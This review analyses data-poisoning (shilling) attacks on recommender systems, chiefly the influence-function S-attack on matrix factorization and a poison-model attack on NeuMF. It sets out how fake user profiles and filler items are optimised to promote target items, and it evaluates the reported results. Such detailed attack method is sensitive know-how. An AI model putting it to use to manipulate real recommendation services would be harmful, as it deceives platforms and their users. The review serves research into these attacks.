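*Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) had already applied influence functions to MF, to explain recommendations by identifying the past ratings behind them. For one user whose predicted rating of *The Lion King* was 4.04 stars, the most influential of the user's 53 ratings was 3 stars for *A Close Shave*, and removing it would change the prediction by an estimated 0.036 stars.

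They checked the method by removing ratings and retraining. The estimated and actual changes correlated at 0.99 on Yelp and 0.98 on MovieLens-1M. This is good evidence that influence functions work for MF despite its flat directions, although the test covered only the single most influential rating for each of 100 predictions. The researchers left out smaller effects because the randomness of retraining would have obscured them, but the S-attack's scores add up many such effects.

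The standard computation avoids inverting the Hessian by solving a linear system iteratively. With 64 factors, this took Cheng and colleagues about 15 minutes per prediction on their Yelp data. Their faster version took 0.77 seconds. It uses only the factors of the user and item in question and the ratings involving either.

This matters for the S-attack because it uses the absolute values of the effects. If the effects kept their signs, the attacker could first add up the gradients of all the target's predicted ratings and then solve one linear system. Instead, a direct implementation must solve a separate system for each of the 11,534 real users. At Cheng and colleagues' speeds, that would take about two and a half hours per target item with the fast method and four months with the standard one. Fang and colleagues do not report running times.

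Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) provide the main evidence for groups in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples, removed each group and retrained a logistic regression model. The influence estimates were often far too small, as in the table above, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects.

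This result is encouraging because the S-attack needs only a ranking, but it is not conclusive. It concerns logistic regression, which is convex, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for other models. They also construct cases where the estimate has the wrong sign. In addition, they sum signed effects, whereas the S-attack discards the signs when computing its scores.

### From the chosen users to a fake profile

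Once it has $\mathcal{S}$, the S-attack builds its fake users one at a time. For each one, it trains the MF model with that user's provisional ratings $w_v$ included. It then uses a projected subgradient method to adjust the ratings, moving them down the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}$ and clipping them to the permitted range until they converge. Finally, it keeps the $n$ items with the largest values in $w_v$ as fillers, gives the target the maximum rating, and redraws each filler's rating from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that item's real ratings.

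Since only the list of fillers survives the redraw, the selection of real users can affect the outcome only by changing which 20 or so items each fake user rates. How it does so depends on the gradient, which keeps all the user factors fixed, as PGA's does. For a filler item $i$ with a positive rating, it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}}{\partial w_{vi}} = \sum_{u\in\mathcal{S}:\; i\in\Gamma_u} g'\left(\hat r_{ui} - \hat r_{ut}\right)\, x_u^\top A_i^{-1} z_v \;+\; \eta.$$

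The sum covers only the chosen users who have item $i$ on their recommendation lists. Unlike in PGA, filler ratings have a gradient here, but only for pushing down the target's competitors. If the fake user's tastes resemble those of the chosen users, a high rating for a competitor would help that competitor, so the optimization lowers the rating. It raises the rating if their tastes are opposed, because a high rating then hurts the competitor. Like PGA's gradient, the formula omits the effect of filler ratings on the fake user's own factors.

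If an item is on none of the chosen users' lists, only the penalty affects its ratings, shrinking them at a constant rate. With 400 users and ten places per list, at least 21,000 of the 25,229 Yelp businesses are on no list. Some of them could still become fillers if their ratings started high, but the paper does not specify the starting ratings.

The redraw then weakens even this effect. An item may have been chosen as a filler because a very high rating would hurt a competitor, but the account ends up rating it near the average.

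The set $\mathcal{S}$ can also go out of date, because the S-attack chooses it only once, before adding any fake users. With an attack size of 3 percent, a typical Yelp business goes from 20 ratings to about 366, nearly all of them fake, so the real users' influence on its predictions may be quite different by the end of the attack.

### How much the selection adds

Fang and colleagues compare several ways of choosing users, keeping the rest of the attack unchanged. They also test a weighted version that keeps all real users in the loss but multiplies each user's term by that user's share of the total influence, $\pi(k,t)/\sum_u \pi(u,t)$. These are the results on Yelp, averaged over ten random target items, with PGA as the baseline.

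| Real users in the attacker's loss | HR@10, attack size 0.5% | HR@10, attack size 3% | Real users reached at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGA baseline | 0.1623 | 0.4924 | 5,679 |
| 400 random users | 0.1647 | 0.4923 | 5,678 |
| All 11,534 users | 0.2304 | 0.5316 | 6,131 |
| 400 most influential users | 0.2262 | 0.5429 | 6,262 |
| All users, weighted by influence | 0.2312 | 0.5501 | 6,345 |

If the attacker has to work with 400 users, choosing them by influence works better than choosing them at random. It gives a hit ratio 5 percentage points higher at an attack size of 3 percent and 6 points higher at 0.5 percent. But an attacker could also optimize for all users. Compared with that, choosing 400 by influence raises the hit ratio by 1.1 points at the larger attack size and lowers it by 0.4 points at the smaller one.

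Across both datasets and all five attack sizes, optimizing for the influential users beat optimizing for the full set in nine of ten comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. The consistency suggests a real advantage, but the paper gives no error bars, and ten target items are few for measuring such a small difference. Weighting also beat selection in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by less than one point.

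The comparisons with the full set also change the relative strength of the penalty $\eta\|w_v\|_1$. Its coefficient stays the same while the rest of the loss shrinks from 11,534 users to 400, so the penalty becomes about 29 times as heavy relative to the rest of the loss. The difference is even larger in the weighted version, where the weights add up to one. Some of the advantage over the full set could come from this stronger penalty. The comparison between random and influential users avoids the problem because both sets have 400 members.

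Most of the attack's success comes from giving an obscure business hundreds of top ratings and does not depend on the selection. With random fillers, PGA reaches 91 percent as many Yelp users as the S-attack at an attack size of 3 percent. A better choice of fillers adds a few points.

Optimizing for 400 random users works no better than PGA, which is surprising because their average loss should resemble everyone's. The narrow sigmoid may explain this, since users contribute almost nothing to its gradient while the target is far below their top ten. Before the attack, only about 17 Yelp users have a typical target in their top ten, and a random sample of 400 would include fewer than one of them on average. The optimization would then start with little gradient to follow, and its fillers would be close to arbitrary, like PGA's.

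Fang and colleagues also tested this way of selecting users on the graph-based recommender from their 2018 paper. For that recommender, a rating's influence is the derivative of the target's visiting probability with respect to one step of the random walk. Optimizing for the 400 most influential users beat optimizing for everyone in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.6 points on average. Optimizing for the selected users was slightly worse on Yelp at an attack size of 3 percent.

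The gains can be larger when the attacker uses influence to choose the fake data directly. In the attack on sequential recommenders, choosing inserted items by influence instead of at random raised the target items' recall by up to 300 percent, although those models differ from matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering.

The most useful comparison missing for the S-attack is with a simpler rule that selects the 400 users for whom the target item is closest to entering the recommendation list. That rule needs only the predicted ratings, not a Hessian, and relates directly to the hit ratio. If it worked as well, the influence function would be unnecessary.

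## Attacking neural collaborative filtering through a poison model

The attacks on matrix factorization need a gradient through the recommender's training, which is harder to get for a neural network. Huang and colleagues avoid needing it by training a copy of the recommender, which they call a poison model. They push this copy towards the state the attacker wants and use its predictions to choose the fake users' filler items.

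### How NeuMF scores an item

Their victim is NeuMF (neural matrix factorization), which *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) introduced as the fullest version of NCF. MF always combines a user's and an item's factors with an inner product, but He and colleagues wanted to learn the formula from data. They worried that an inner product of short vectors cannot represent some patterns of taste. In their example, user 2 is similar to both user 1 and user 3, and a new user resembles user 1 most, then user 3, then user 2. In two dimensions, any vector placed closest to user 1 is also closer to user 2 than to user 3, which is the wrong order. More factors would solve this, but they could also make the model memorize sparse data.

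NeuMF keeps four tables of latent factors, two for users and two for items. One user vector $x_u^G$ and one item vector $y_i^G$ go into a product branch. The other pair, $x_u^M$ and $y_i^M$, goes into a network branch. The predicted score is

$$\hat r_{ui} = \sigma\!\left(h^\top \begin{bmatrix} x_u^G \odot y_i^G \\ \phi\big(x_u^M, y_i^M\big)\end{bmatrix}\right), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

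where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $\phi$ is the network, and the output weights $h$ combine the two branches.

Huang and colleagues describe the product branch as an inner product, but in the original design the products stay separate until the output layer, which gives each its own weight. For example, Ana's factors (2, 1) and film T's factors (1.0, 0.5) multiply element by element to give (2.0, 0.5). MF adds these to get 2.5. With output weights of 0.5 and 2, NeuMF gets 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. If the network branch contributes −0.5, the total is 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.82. NeuMF reduces to MF when all the output weights equal 1 and the network branch and sigmoid are removed.

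The network branch joins the two vectors end to end and passes them through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero, and each is half as wide as the one before, for instance 32, 16 and 8 units. Without these hidden layers, the branch's score would be a number for the user plus a number for the item, so every user would see the items in the same order. He and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M by ranking one film that each user had really watched against 100 random ones. With no hidden layers, the film reached the top ten for 45 percent of users, about as often as when they ranked films by popularity. One hidden layer raised this to 69 percent and four raised it to 71 percent. (These hit ratios measure accuracy on a short list of candidates, so they are far higher than the hit ratios of target items in this report.)

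Training uses clicks. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of observed clicks and $\mathcal{E}^-$ a random sample of empty cells, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}} \log \hat r_{ui} \;-\; \sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}^-} \log\left(1-\hat r_{ui}\right).$$

WRMF fits every empty cell with a low weight, while NeuMF samples four empty cells for each click and picks new ones in every pass over the data. NeuMF's result also depends on its random starting values, so He and colleagues recommend training its two branches separately and then joining them.

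### Why the MF gradients do not carry over

PGA starts from a least-squares formula for an item's factors, and NeuMF has no such formula. Even the product branch alone, with equal output weights and fixed user vectors, leads to the condition

$$\sum_{u} \left(c_{ui} - \sigma\big(x_u^\top y_i\big)\right) x_u = 0,$$

where $c_{ui}$ is 1 for a click and 0 for a sampled empty cell. The unknown $y_i$ is inside the sigmoid, so training has to find it by trial and improvement. An attacker could still differentiate this condition, as Li and colleagues did for MF. But NeuMF's items also share the network and its output weights. In MF with fixed users, a fake click on a filler changes only that filler's factors. In NeuMF, it also shifts weights that every prediction uses, so the attacker can no longer work out the effect one item at a time.

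Attacks on image classifiers often adjust the input slightly, for example by changing a pixel's brightness. NeuMF's inputs are a user's number and an item's number, which cannot be adjusted gradually. The clicks enter only through the training loss, as in WRMF, so the attacker must differentiate through training to get a gradient for them.

Huang and colleagues reject that option because it would take too much computation. They estimate that adjusting one fake user's ratings by small steps could take thousands of updates, each followed by retraining. On MovieLens-100K, an attack size of 5 percent means 47 fake users, so a thousand updates for each would take 47,000 training runs to promote a single film. Randomness in training can also hide the effect of a small change in one rating. To measure an attack's success, they train the victim model 30 times and average the results.

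They also leave the S-attack out of their comparison, because it would first require deriving an influence function for NCF. This could be difficult, since influence functions assume that the training loss has a minimum, and NCF's may not have one. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) points out that halving all the factors in the product branch and quadrupling the output weights changes no prediction. If the operator penalizes only the size of the factors, training can keep lowering the loss this way without ever reaching a minimum.

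### The attack step by step

The poison model has the same structure, settings and training data as the victim, at least in the main experiments. The attack builds fake users one at a time:

1. Create an account whose only rating is the maximum rating for the target item.
2. Train a fresh copy of NeuMF on the real users, the earlier fake users and this account, using the ordinary loss.
3. Continue training the copy with the attacker's loss added.
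4. Read the copy's predicted score for the new account on every item.
5. Multiply each score by the item's selection probability, which starts at 1. Take the $n$ items with the highest results as fillers, leaving out the target.
6. Multiply the selection probability of each chosen item by $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1.
7. Give the account ratings for its fillers, add it to the data, and return to step 1.

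Each fake account rates 30 filler items by default. On MovieLens-1M, Huang and colleagues build five accounts per round to save time. The victim model, NeuMF, treats every rating as a click, so the attack's influence on it depends entirely on which items the fake accounts rate. The values of the filler ratings affect only how ordinary the accounts look.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\left(\|\hat r_v\|_2^2 + \eta \sum_{u} \ell_u\right),$$

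where $\hat r_v$ is the vector of predicted scores for the new account and $\ell_u$ is the log-score hinge from earlier, summed over the real users who have not rated the target.

The weight $\lambda$ (not the size penalty in the MF loss) balances accuracy against the attack. The copy remains an ordinary recommender if $\lambda$ is too small, and stops predicting what real users like if it is too large. The victim will never resemble such an inaccurate copy, because the victim's operator checks accuracy before using a model. Huang and colleagues choose a starting value that makes the validation loss and the attack loss roughly equal. Their defaults are $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\eta = 100$, so the hinge terms have a total weight of 1 and the squared scores have a weight of 0.01.

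With the margin $\kappa$ set to 1, the hinge loss keeps raising the target's score until it is about 2.7 times that of the lowest-scoring item on the user's list. Since no score can exceed 1, the target cannot reach this ratio for any user whose lowest-scoring listed item is above 0.37. For those users, the loss keeps raising the target's score even after it has entered their list, so part of the optimization goes toward users who already have the target recommended to them.

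The loss suggests why the resulting fillers might work. Step 3 moves the target's factors towards users who do not yet see it. The account has clicked only the target, which keeps its own factors close to the target's, so its predicted favorites shift towards items those users like. Using these items as fillers links the target to them. Without step 3, the account's highest predicted scores would go to items that the target's existing audience likes, and those fillers would mostly tie the target more closely to people who already know it.

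A run with $\lambda = 0$ would test this explanation, since it would keep everything except the push in step 3. Huang and colleagues do not report one, so we can't tell how much of the success comes from step 3 and how much from choosing items that go well with the target.

### Predicted scores in place of real ratings

In the attacker's original problem, the fake ratings affect the hinge terms only through training, so the gradient of those terms with respect to the ratings requires second derivatives, which Tang and colleagues computed by unrolling. Huang and colleagues replace the fake user's actual ratings with the copy's predictions for that user. Every term in the loss then depends directly on the copy's current parameters, so standard backpropagation can minimize it using only first derivatives.

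The drawback is that step 3 adjusts real users' factors and the shared network directly, whereas an attacker can influence them only through fake accounts' clicks. The copy may therefore reach a state that no set of fake users could produce.

Choosing a fake user's clicks from the copy's scores is also a guess. Training makes a recommender give high scores to items that a user has clicked, so Huang and colleagues reason that clicks on high-scoring items would fit the poisoned state. But the same clicks can fit many states, and training on them may lead to a different one, especially since there are only 31 of them alongside 100,000 real clicks. The method doesn't guarantee that the victim reaches the same state as the copy, or even that a new fake user raises the hit ratio.

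The loop limits how far such errors can build up. Each round trains a new copy on the accounts chosen so far, so the next choice starts from their actual effect. Huang and colleagues also mention a variant that adds fillers one by one and stops when the hit ratio begins to fall. This would test each choice directly, but 47 accounts with 30 fillers each would need up to 1,410 training runs, and several times as many to average out the randomness.

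*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that needs less computation to find an item that can help the target get into people's recommendation lists. For each candidate, it runs one round of an attack that promotes the candidate on a substitute model, using a single batch of data, and records how far the attacker's loss falls. The candidate with the largest drop becomes the "trigger item". The fake users then click both the trigger and the target, so that promoting the trigger also helps the target. This makes explicit the link between items that the poison model creates indirectly. The attack was tested on WRMF and two autoencoders, so how well it would work on NCF is unknown.

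In federated recommenders, users' devices compute the model's updates and send them in. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* describes an attack in which malicious clients upload poisoned gradients. The attacker can send the desired parameter change directly instead of guessing which clicks would cause it.

### How much the choice of fillers adds

The most direct evidence for the method comes from comparing it with the random attack. In both attacks, every fake user clicks the target and the same number of fillers, and the victim model doesn't use the ratings' values, so any difference in the hit ratio must come from the choice of fillers. At an attack size of 5 percent on MovieLens-100K, random targets reached an HR@10 of 1.51 percent with the poison model's fillers and 0.78 percent with random fillers. For films with fewer than six ratings,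 the figures were 2.06 and 0.25 percent, which means the target appeared in the top ten of about 19 real users instead of two.

The gain for unpopular films is convincing, because the standard deviation across the ten targets was 1.0 percentage point for the poison model and 0.16 points for the random attack. The gain for random targets is less certain, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. On the Last.fm music data, this gain was 0.3 points (2.43 against 2.16 percent), much smaller than the variation of about one point in each result.

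PGA did little better than the random attack, reaching 0.90 percent for random targets on MovieLens-100K. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attack designed for an inner product does not suit a nonlinear model. A simpler explanation is that PGA's formulas leave the fillers of a pure promotion attack at their random starting values. If Huang and colleagues' version follows those formulas, it should perform like the random attack on any recommender.

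A second experiment removes the requirement that fake users click the target. Each attack fills all 31 places by its own rule, and the poison model takes the 31 highest scores with $\delta = 1$. These are the values of HR@10 for random targets on MovieLens-100K, where it was 0.0025 before any attack:

| Attack size | Random | Bandwagon | PGA | Poison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 |
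| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0034 |
| 3% | 0.0024 | 0.0028 | 0.0027 | 0.0043 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | **0.0064** |

The baselines achieve almost nothing, which is unsurprising because 47 accounts that each pick 31 of 1,682 films at random will, on average, click the target less than once in total. The poison model still raises the number of real users reached from about 2.4 to 6.0. When the fake users are required to click the target, it reaches 14.

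Huang and colleagues do not say that they kept the target out of the 31 chosen items. Since step 3 raises the target's scores, the copy may well have ranked it among the fake users' favorites. If so, the experiment shows that the poison model can identify the target as a useful item to click, which the baselines cannot do, but it gives little evidence that well-chosen fillers can promote a film that no fake user has clicked. Repeating the experiment with the target barred from the list would settle the question.

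### The number of fillers and the role of delta

Huang and colleagues varied the number of fillers from 10 to 50 for unpopular targets. On MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio rose until there were 20 fillers and then fell. On Last.fm, it fell first and then rose. They suggest that a short profile has too little influence, while a long one includes useless items or even items that compete with the target. That could explain the pattern for MovieLens, but not the opposite one for Last.fm.

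Both patterns may be mostly noise. The tests used an attack size of 1 percent, or nine accounts on MovieLens-100K. With 30 fillers, the attack reached fewer than two real users on average, and the standard deviation across targets was larger than that average. The safer conclusion is that more fillers do not reliably help, which suits an attacker who wants short, ordinary-looking profiles.

The factor $\delta$ prevents the fake users from all rating the same items. The quantity that $\delta$ reduces is called a selection probability, but the method draws nothing at random. Suppose the copy predicts scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.40 for items A to E in every round, and each account needs two fillers.

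| Fake user | Fillers with δ = 1 | Fillers with δ = 0.9 | Fillers with δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Second | A, B | A, C | C, D |
| Third | A, B | A, B | E, A |

With $\delta = 0.9$, the attack soon reuses high-scoring items as fillers, and the only other items it picks are those with similar scores. With $\delta = 0.3$, an item that has been a filler once needs more than three times the score of an unused item to be chosen over it, so the attack quickly moves on to lower-ranked items. Once every item has been a filler, the attack resets all the selection probabilities to 1.

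The default $\delta$ is 0.9 for MovieLens-100K, 0.8 for MovieLens-1M and 0.3 for Last.fm. In the examples that Huang and colleagues plot, the most common filler on MovieLens-100K appears in 13 of the 47 fake users, while no filler on Last.fm appears more than twice. They recommend a lower $\delta$ for sparser data because the copy's predictions are less reliable there and the target benefits from links with more items. At 0.3, the copy's ranking also matters less. The 35 fake users on Last.fm have 1,050 places for fillers, and the catalogue has 1,594 artists. With almost no repeats, the fillers cover at least a third of the catalogue, which may be why the attack beats random fillers by so little on that data.

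On MovieLens-100K, values of $\delta$ below 1 generally helped, and about 0.9 worked best. The gain from varying the fillers makes sense if each new account that copies an earlier one adds less than the last. The main results for this dataset also use 0.9, so they show the attack at its best setting. The attack did not beat every baseline at some other values of $\delta$.

### What all the hit ratios add up to

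The hit ratio rises by a larger factor for unpopular targets than for random ones. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because items compete for a fixed total hit ratio and unpopular items have fewer close competitors. They put the total at 1, but it is K (10 here) when every user gets a full list of K recommendations.

The error affects how to interpret the reported numbers. If the hit ratios of the 1,682 films added up to 1, the average HR@10 would be 0.06 percent, and the random targets would start at four times the average. The true average is 0.6 percent, so they start at less than half of it. The error also weakens the explanation, because a film that rises to 2 percent takes up only 0.02 of a total of 10, or one place in 500, which leaves plenty of room for others to rise.

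Part of the contrast comes from the different starting hit ratios. On Last.fm, the hit ratio for unpopular artists rises from 0.03 to 1.6 percent, which is more than a 50-fold increase. For randomly chosen artists it rises from 0.24 to 2.4 percent, which is a larger gain in users but only a tenfold increase.

### Fake users built for other recommenders

An attacker may not need a neural copy of the model to attack NCF. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) optimized fake users against a nearest-neighbour recommender. Their loss falls when a fake user becomes one of a real user's closest neighbours and when the target item overtakes the items on that user's recommendation list. They then added the same fake users to the training data of an NCF model.

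On MovieLens-100K, with an attack size of 2 percent, the optimized accounts raised HR@20 from 0.79 to 2.47 percent. The random attack raised it to only 1.54 percent, so the optimized accounts gained about 2.2 times as much. In Huang and colleagues' tests with random targets on the same dataset, the poison model gained 2.3 to 2.7 times as much as the random attack at attack sizes from 1 to 5 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their targets, list lengths and numbers of fillers (106 against 30), but it suggests that much of the benefit may come from choosing fillers that suit real users, which a simpler model can also do. The poison model's much larger advantage for unpopular films is better evidence that a copy of the victim is worth training.

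Chen and colleagues conclude that NCF resists poisoning better than MF, and credit its mix of linear and nonlinear parts, but their results do not support a general claim that NCF is safer. On their Amazon video data, the attack multiplied the hit ratio by 59 for NCF and by 123 for an MF model trained to rank clicked items above others. NCF started from a higher hit ratio, so the final values were much closer, at 33 percent for NCF and 41 percent for MF. At an attack size of 0.5 percent, NCF was more vulnerable than MF. On MovieLens, with an attack size of 2 percent, both models ended at the same hit ratio of 2.47 percent.

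### Whether NeuMF is a realistic victim

Huang and colleagues chose NeuMF as a typical deep recommender, at a time when researchers believed that such models outperformed MF. He and colleagues had reported that NeuMF was 4.5 to 4.9 percent more accurate than two strong MF methods, on average. Rendle and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same data and evaluation code, but tuned the MF model carefully. They trained it with the same kind of loss as NeuMF. These are the shares of users whose held-out item reached the top ten among 101 candidates:

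| Model | MovieLens-1M | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.4535 | 0.2740 |
| NeuMF | 0.7093 | 0.8777 |
| WRMF | 0.7111 | 0.8762 |
| Tuned MF | **0.7294** | **0.8895** |

The NeuMF figures come from a later replication. The original figures were slightly higher, partly because He and colleagues had used the test data to pick the best training round. Tuned MF was still more accurate than the original NeuMF results in all but one case. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might also improve NeuMF, and that other datasets might favor it.

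A neural network can in theory approximate any continuous function, including the inner product. But Rendle and colleagues found that learning an inner product accurately takes a large network and a lot of data unless the vectors have very few dimensions. A service with MF can also find a user's best items with fast search methods designed for inner products, whereas NeuMF has to run its network for every user-item pair. Rendle and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation for picking items from a large catalogue in production. A service could still use such a network to reorder a short list of candidates, but the attacker would then also have to get the target onto that list.

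Many newer attack papers test models other than NeuMF. Xie and colleagues, for example, use two MF models and two graph-based models to illustrate the problem of attacking an unknown recommender. When NeuMF appears, it may differ from the original. The two versions in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* take a user's whole row of ratings as input, along with attributes such as age, and have no product branch. Because the ratings are an input, an attacker can differentiate the network with respect to them, which removes one of the obstacles that led Huang and colleagues to the poison model. This does not provide the whole gradient, since a fake user's ratings still affect real users' predictions only through training.

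## Attacks with partial data or the wrong model

Most of the results so far assume an attacker who knows every real rating and trains a copy of the victim model. A real attacker has only the ratings a crawler can collect and must guess which model the service runs.

### Missing ratings

Fang and colleagues tested the S-attack on a partial crawl. The attacker starts with the users who rated the target item, adds the other items those users rated, then adds everyone who rated those items, and continues until the data reaches a set size. The attacker uses only this data to choose the influential users and build the fake ones. The attacker also has to guess the number of latent factors, which is 64 in the victim model.

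With an attack size of 3 percent, the hit ratio rose as the attacker saw more ratings, and it stayed higher for the S-attack than for Li and colleagues' disguised variant. Guessing the wrong number of factors made little difference. Fang and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't give the numerical values.

An attacker could realistically collect data in this order if a business's page lists its reviewers and each reviewer's page lists their other reviews. This order also gives the attacker the most useful data first, since the existing raters determine how easily the target's factors move. A typical Yelp business has 20 raters with about 44 ratings each, so the first two steps require fewer than 900 ratings, or 0.2 percent of the data.

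But at an attack size of 3 percent, knowing the ratings makes little difference. Fake users with random fillers, which need almost no data, reached 49 percent of real Yelp users, compared with 54 percent for the fully informed S-attack. Partial data can therefore lower the hit ratio by only about five points, unless it leads to fillers that are worse than random. At an attack size of 0.3 percent, random fillers reached 2.2 percent of users and the informed attack reached 6.4 percent, so partial data could cause a proportionally larger drop for an attacker with few accounts. The partial-data test did not cover attacks that small.

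Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of partial data on MovieLens-1M. In one, the attacker knows 30 percent of the ratings. In the other, the attacker knows every rating by 30 percent of the users. The victim always trains on everything. These are the values of HR@10 for random targets at an attack size of 5 percent, or about 300 fake users:

| Attack | All ratings known | 30% of ratings known | 30% of users known |
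|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Random | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0057 |
| PGA | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| Poison model | **0.0099** | **0.0092** | **0.0091** |

With partial data, the poison model reaches about 55 real users instead of 60, which Huang and colleagues call a slight loss. The random attack reaches 42 with no data, so much of the remaining effect doesn't depend on data. The poison model's advantage over the random attack falls from 0.0030 to 0.0023 or 0.0022, so the attacker loses about a quarter of the benefit of having data.

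Even that estimate is unreliable. The bandwagon attack's hit ratio fell by a quarter or more, although only three of each account's 30 fillers depend on the data. Huang and colleagues conclude that the bandwagon attack and PGA rely heavily on complete data, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation, since the test has only five target films. If chance can produce a drop of 0.0020, we can infer little from a drop of 0.0007.

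MovieLens-1M also makes this test easier for the attacker. Thirty percent of it is still 300,000 ratings, or about 81 per film, four times as many as the average business has in the complete Yelp data. An attacker who saw only 30 percent of a sparse dataset would have far less to learn from.

Crawled data can also contain errors, which neither test includes. Wang and colleagues describe RAPU, an attack designed for incomplete and noisy ratings. It combines two-level optimization with a probabilistic model that accounts for the gaps and errors. Xie and colleagues include RAPU in their comparisons but give every attacker the complete data, so their results do not show how well it works with missing ratings.

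### The right family with the wrong network

An attacker might correctly guess that the victim is NeuMF but not know how its network is built. To test this, Huang and colleagues kept the fake users from their main experiments and changed the number of layers in the victim's network branch. They do not say how many layers either version has. At an attack size of 5 percent, the HR@10 values were:

| Data and targets | Poison model, same network | Poison model, different network | Random attack, different network |
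|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.0151 | 0.0150 | 0.0083 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0.0206 | 0.0141 | 0.0030 |
| Last.fm, random | 0.0243 | 0.0214 | 0.0189 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.0161 | 0.0184 | 0.0101 |

The attack lost almost a third of its effect on unpopular films but did slightly better than before on unpopular artists. At this attack size, it still beat the random attack in all four cases. With fewer accounts, it lost its advantage on Last.fm. At an attack size of 1 percent, the poison model reached 0.0022 for random artists, compared with 0.0024 for the random attack and 0.0028 for PGA.

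Huang and colleagues emphasize that the attack raised the hit ratio of random artists about 23-fold on the changed network. This multiple is larger than on the original network, even though the absolute gain was smaller, mostly because the hit ratio before the attack was 0.0009 on the changed network and 0.0024 on the original.

This tests transfer, meaning the effect of fake users on a model other than the one used to create them. The test is mild because both networks train on the same data with the same loss and keep the product branch.

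### Transfer to other kinds of recommender

Tang and colleagues ran a harder test on check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service. They removed users and venues with fewer than 15 check-ins, which left about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. The attacker added 131 fake users, 1 percent of the number of real users, to promote five venues at once. Each victim model then trained from scratch on the combined data.

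Two of the victims, WRMF and the item autoencoder, are also surrogates. The other four differ from the surrogates in various ways:

- **NCF** is NeuMF with one hidden layer.
- **Mult-VAE** is a variational autoencoder. It compresses a user's clicks into a probability distribution over short vectors and predicts the user's preferences from that.
- **CML** (collaborative metric learning) places users and items in a space and recommends the items closest to the user, instead of taking inner products.
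- **ItemCF** (item-based collaborative filtering) has no latent factors. It recommends items whose past visitors overlap with those of the items a user has already chosen.

Tang and colleagues first promoted popular venues and compared several ways of building the fake users. When the victim was WRMF or the item autoencoder, the attack built on the same model did best. Fake users built on WRMF with a partly unrolled gradient transferred well to all the other victims. A WRMF attack that used only the direct part of the gradient did much worse in most cases. This is better evidence for differentiating through training than the synthetic test, because here the victims are different models. Random fillers sometimes worked, but their results varied widely between victims.

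The autoencoder attack was especially effective against Mult-VAE, perhaps because Mult-VAE is also an autoencoder. Using distances gave CML little protection. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the fake users pull the target towards real users, which raises the inner product and shortens the distance. ItemCF resisted most of the attacks, but not the one built on WRMF.

For that attack, Tang and colleagues also varied the popularity of the target venues. The table shows HR@50 before and after the attack, in percent.

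| Popularity of targets | WRMF | Item autoencoder | NCF | Mult-VAE | CML | ItemCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of venues | 10.1 → 14.1 | 10.4 → 12.7 | 11.8 → 12.5 | 9.6 → 16.8 | 11.6 → 16.0 | 15.0 → 25.5 |
| Next 20% | 3.5 → 5.9 | 3.7 → 4.6 | 2.9 → 5.8 | 2.3 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 4.8 | 2.2 → 8.1 |
| Next 25% | 0.7 → 2.9 | 0.6 → 2.1 | 1.1 → 2.6 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 1.7 → 2.3 |
| Bottom half | 0.05 → 1.8 | 0.05 → 1.4 | 0.2 → 1.8 | 0.3 → 1.1 | 0.2 → 1.7 | 0.7 → 1.9 |

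The attacker trained on WRMF, but the attack sometimes worked better on other models. For the most popular venues, the hit ratio rose by 4 points on WRMF, 7 on Mult-VAE and more than 10 on ItemCF. On NCF it rose by less than one point, or about 100 real users. For the next group of venues, however, it rose slightly more on NCF than on WRMF. Averaged over the four groups, the gain on NCF was about two-thirds of the gain on WRMF.

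ItemCF's weakness would make sense if the optimized fake users share many of their fillers. ItemCF measures how much two venues' visitors overlap, and each account that clicks both the target and a filler increases that overlap. Random fillers would be spread too thinly across such a large catalogue to have much effect. If 131 accounts each clicked 33 random venues, the average venue would get only 0.3 fake clicks.

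Tang and colleagues list the attack's weak performance on obscure venues as a limitation, and suggest that this is because these venues start farther from real users in the latent space. In WRMF, the gain shrinks from 4 points for the most popular venues to 1.8 for the least popular half, but in NCF it is larger for the least popular half than for the most popular venues. Five average venues would together reach at most 1.8 percent of users, so even the 1.8-point gain gave venues that almost nobody saw a normal amount of exposure.

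This differs from the earlier finding that items with few ratings are the easiest to move, because that finding concerned models that ignore empty cells. In WRMF, an obscure venue's many empty cells count as zeros, which also hold down its predicted scores.

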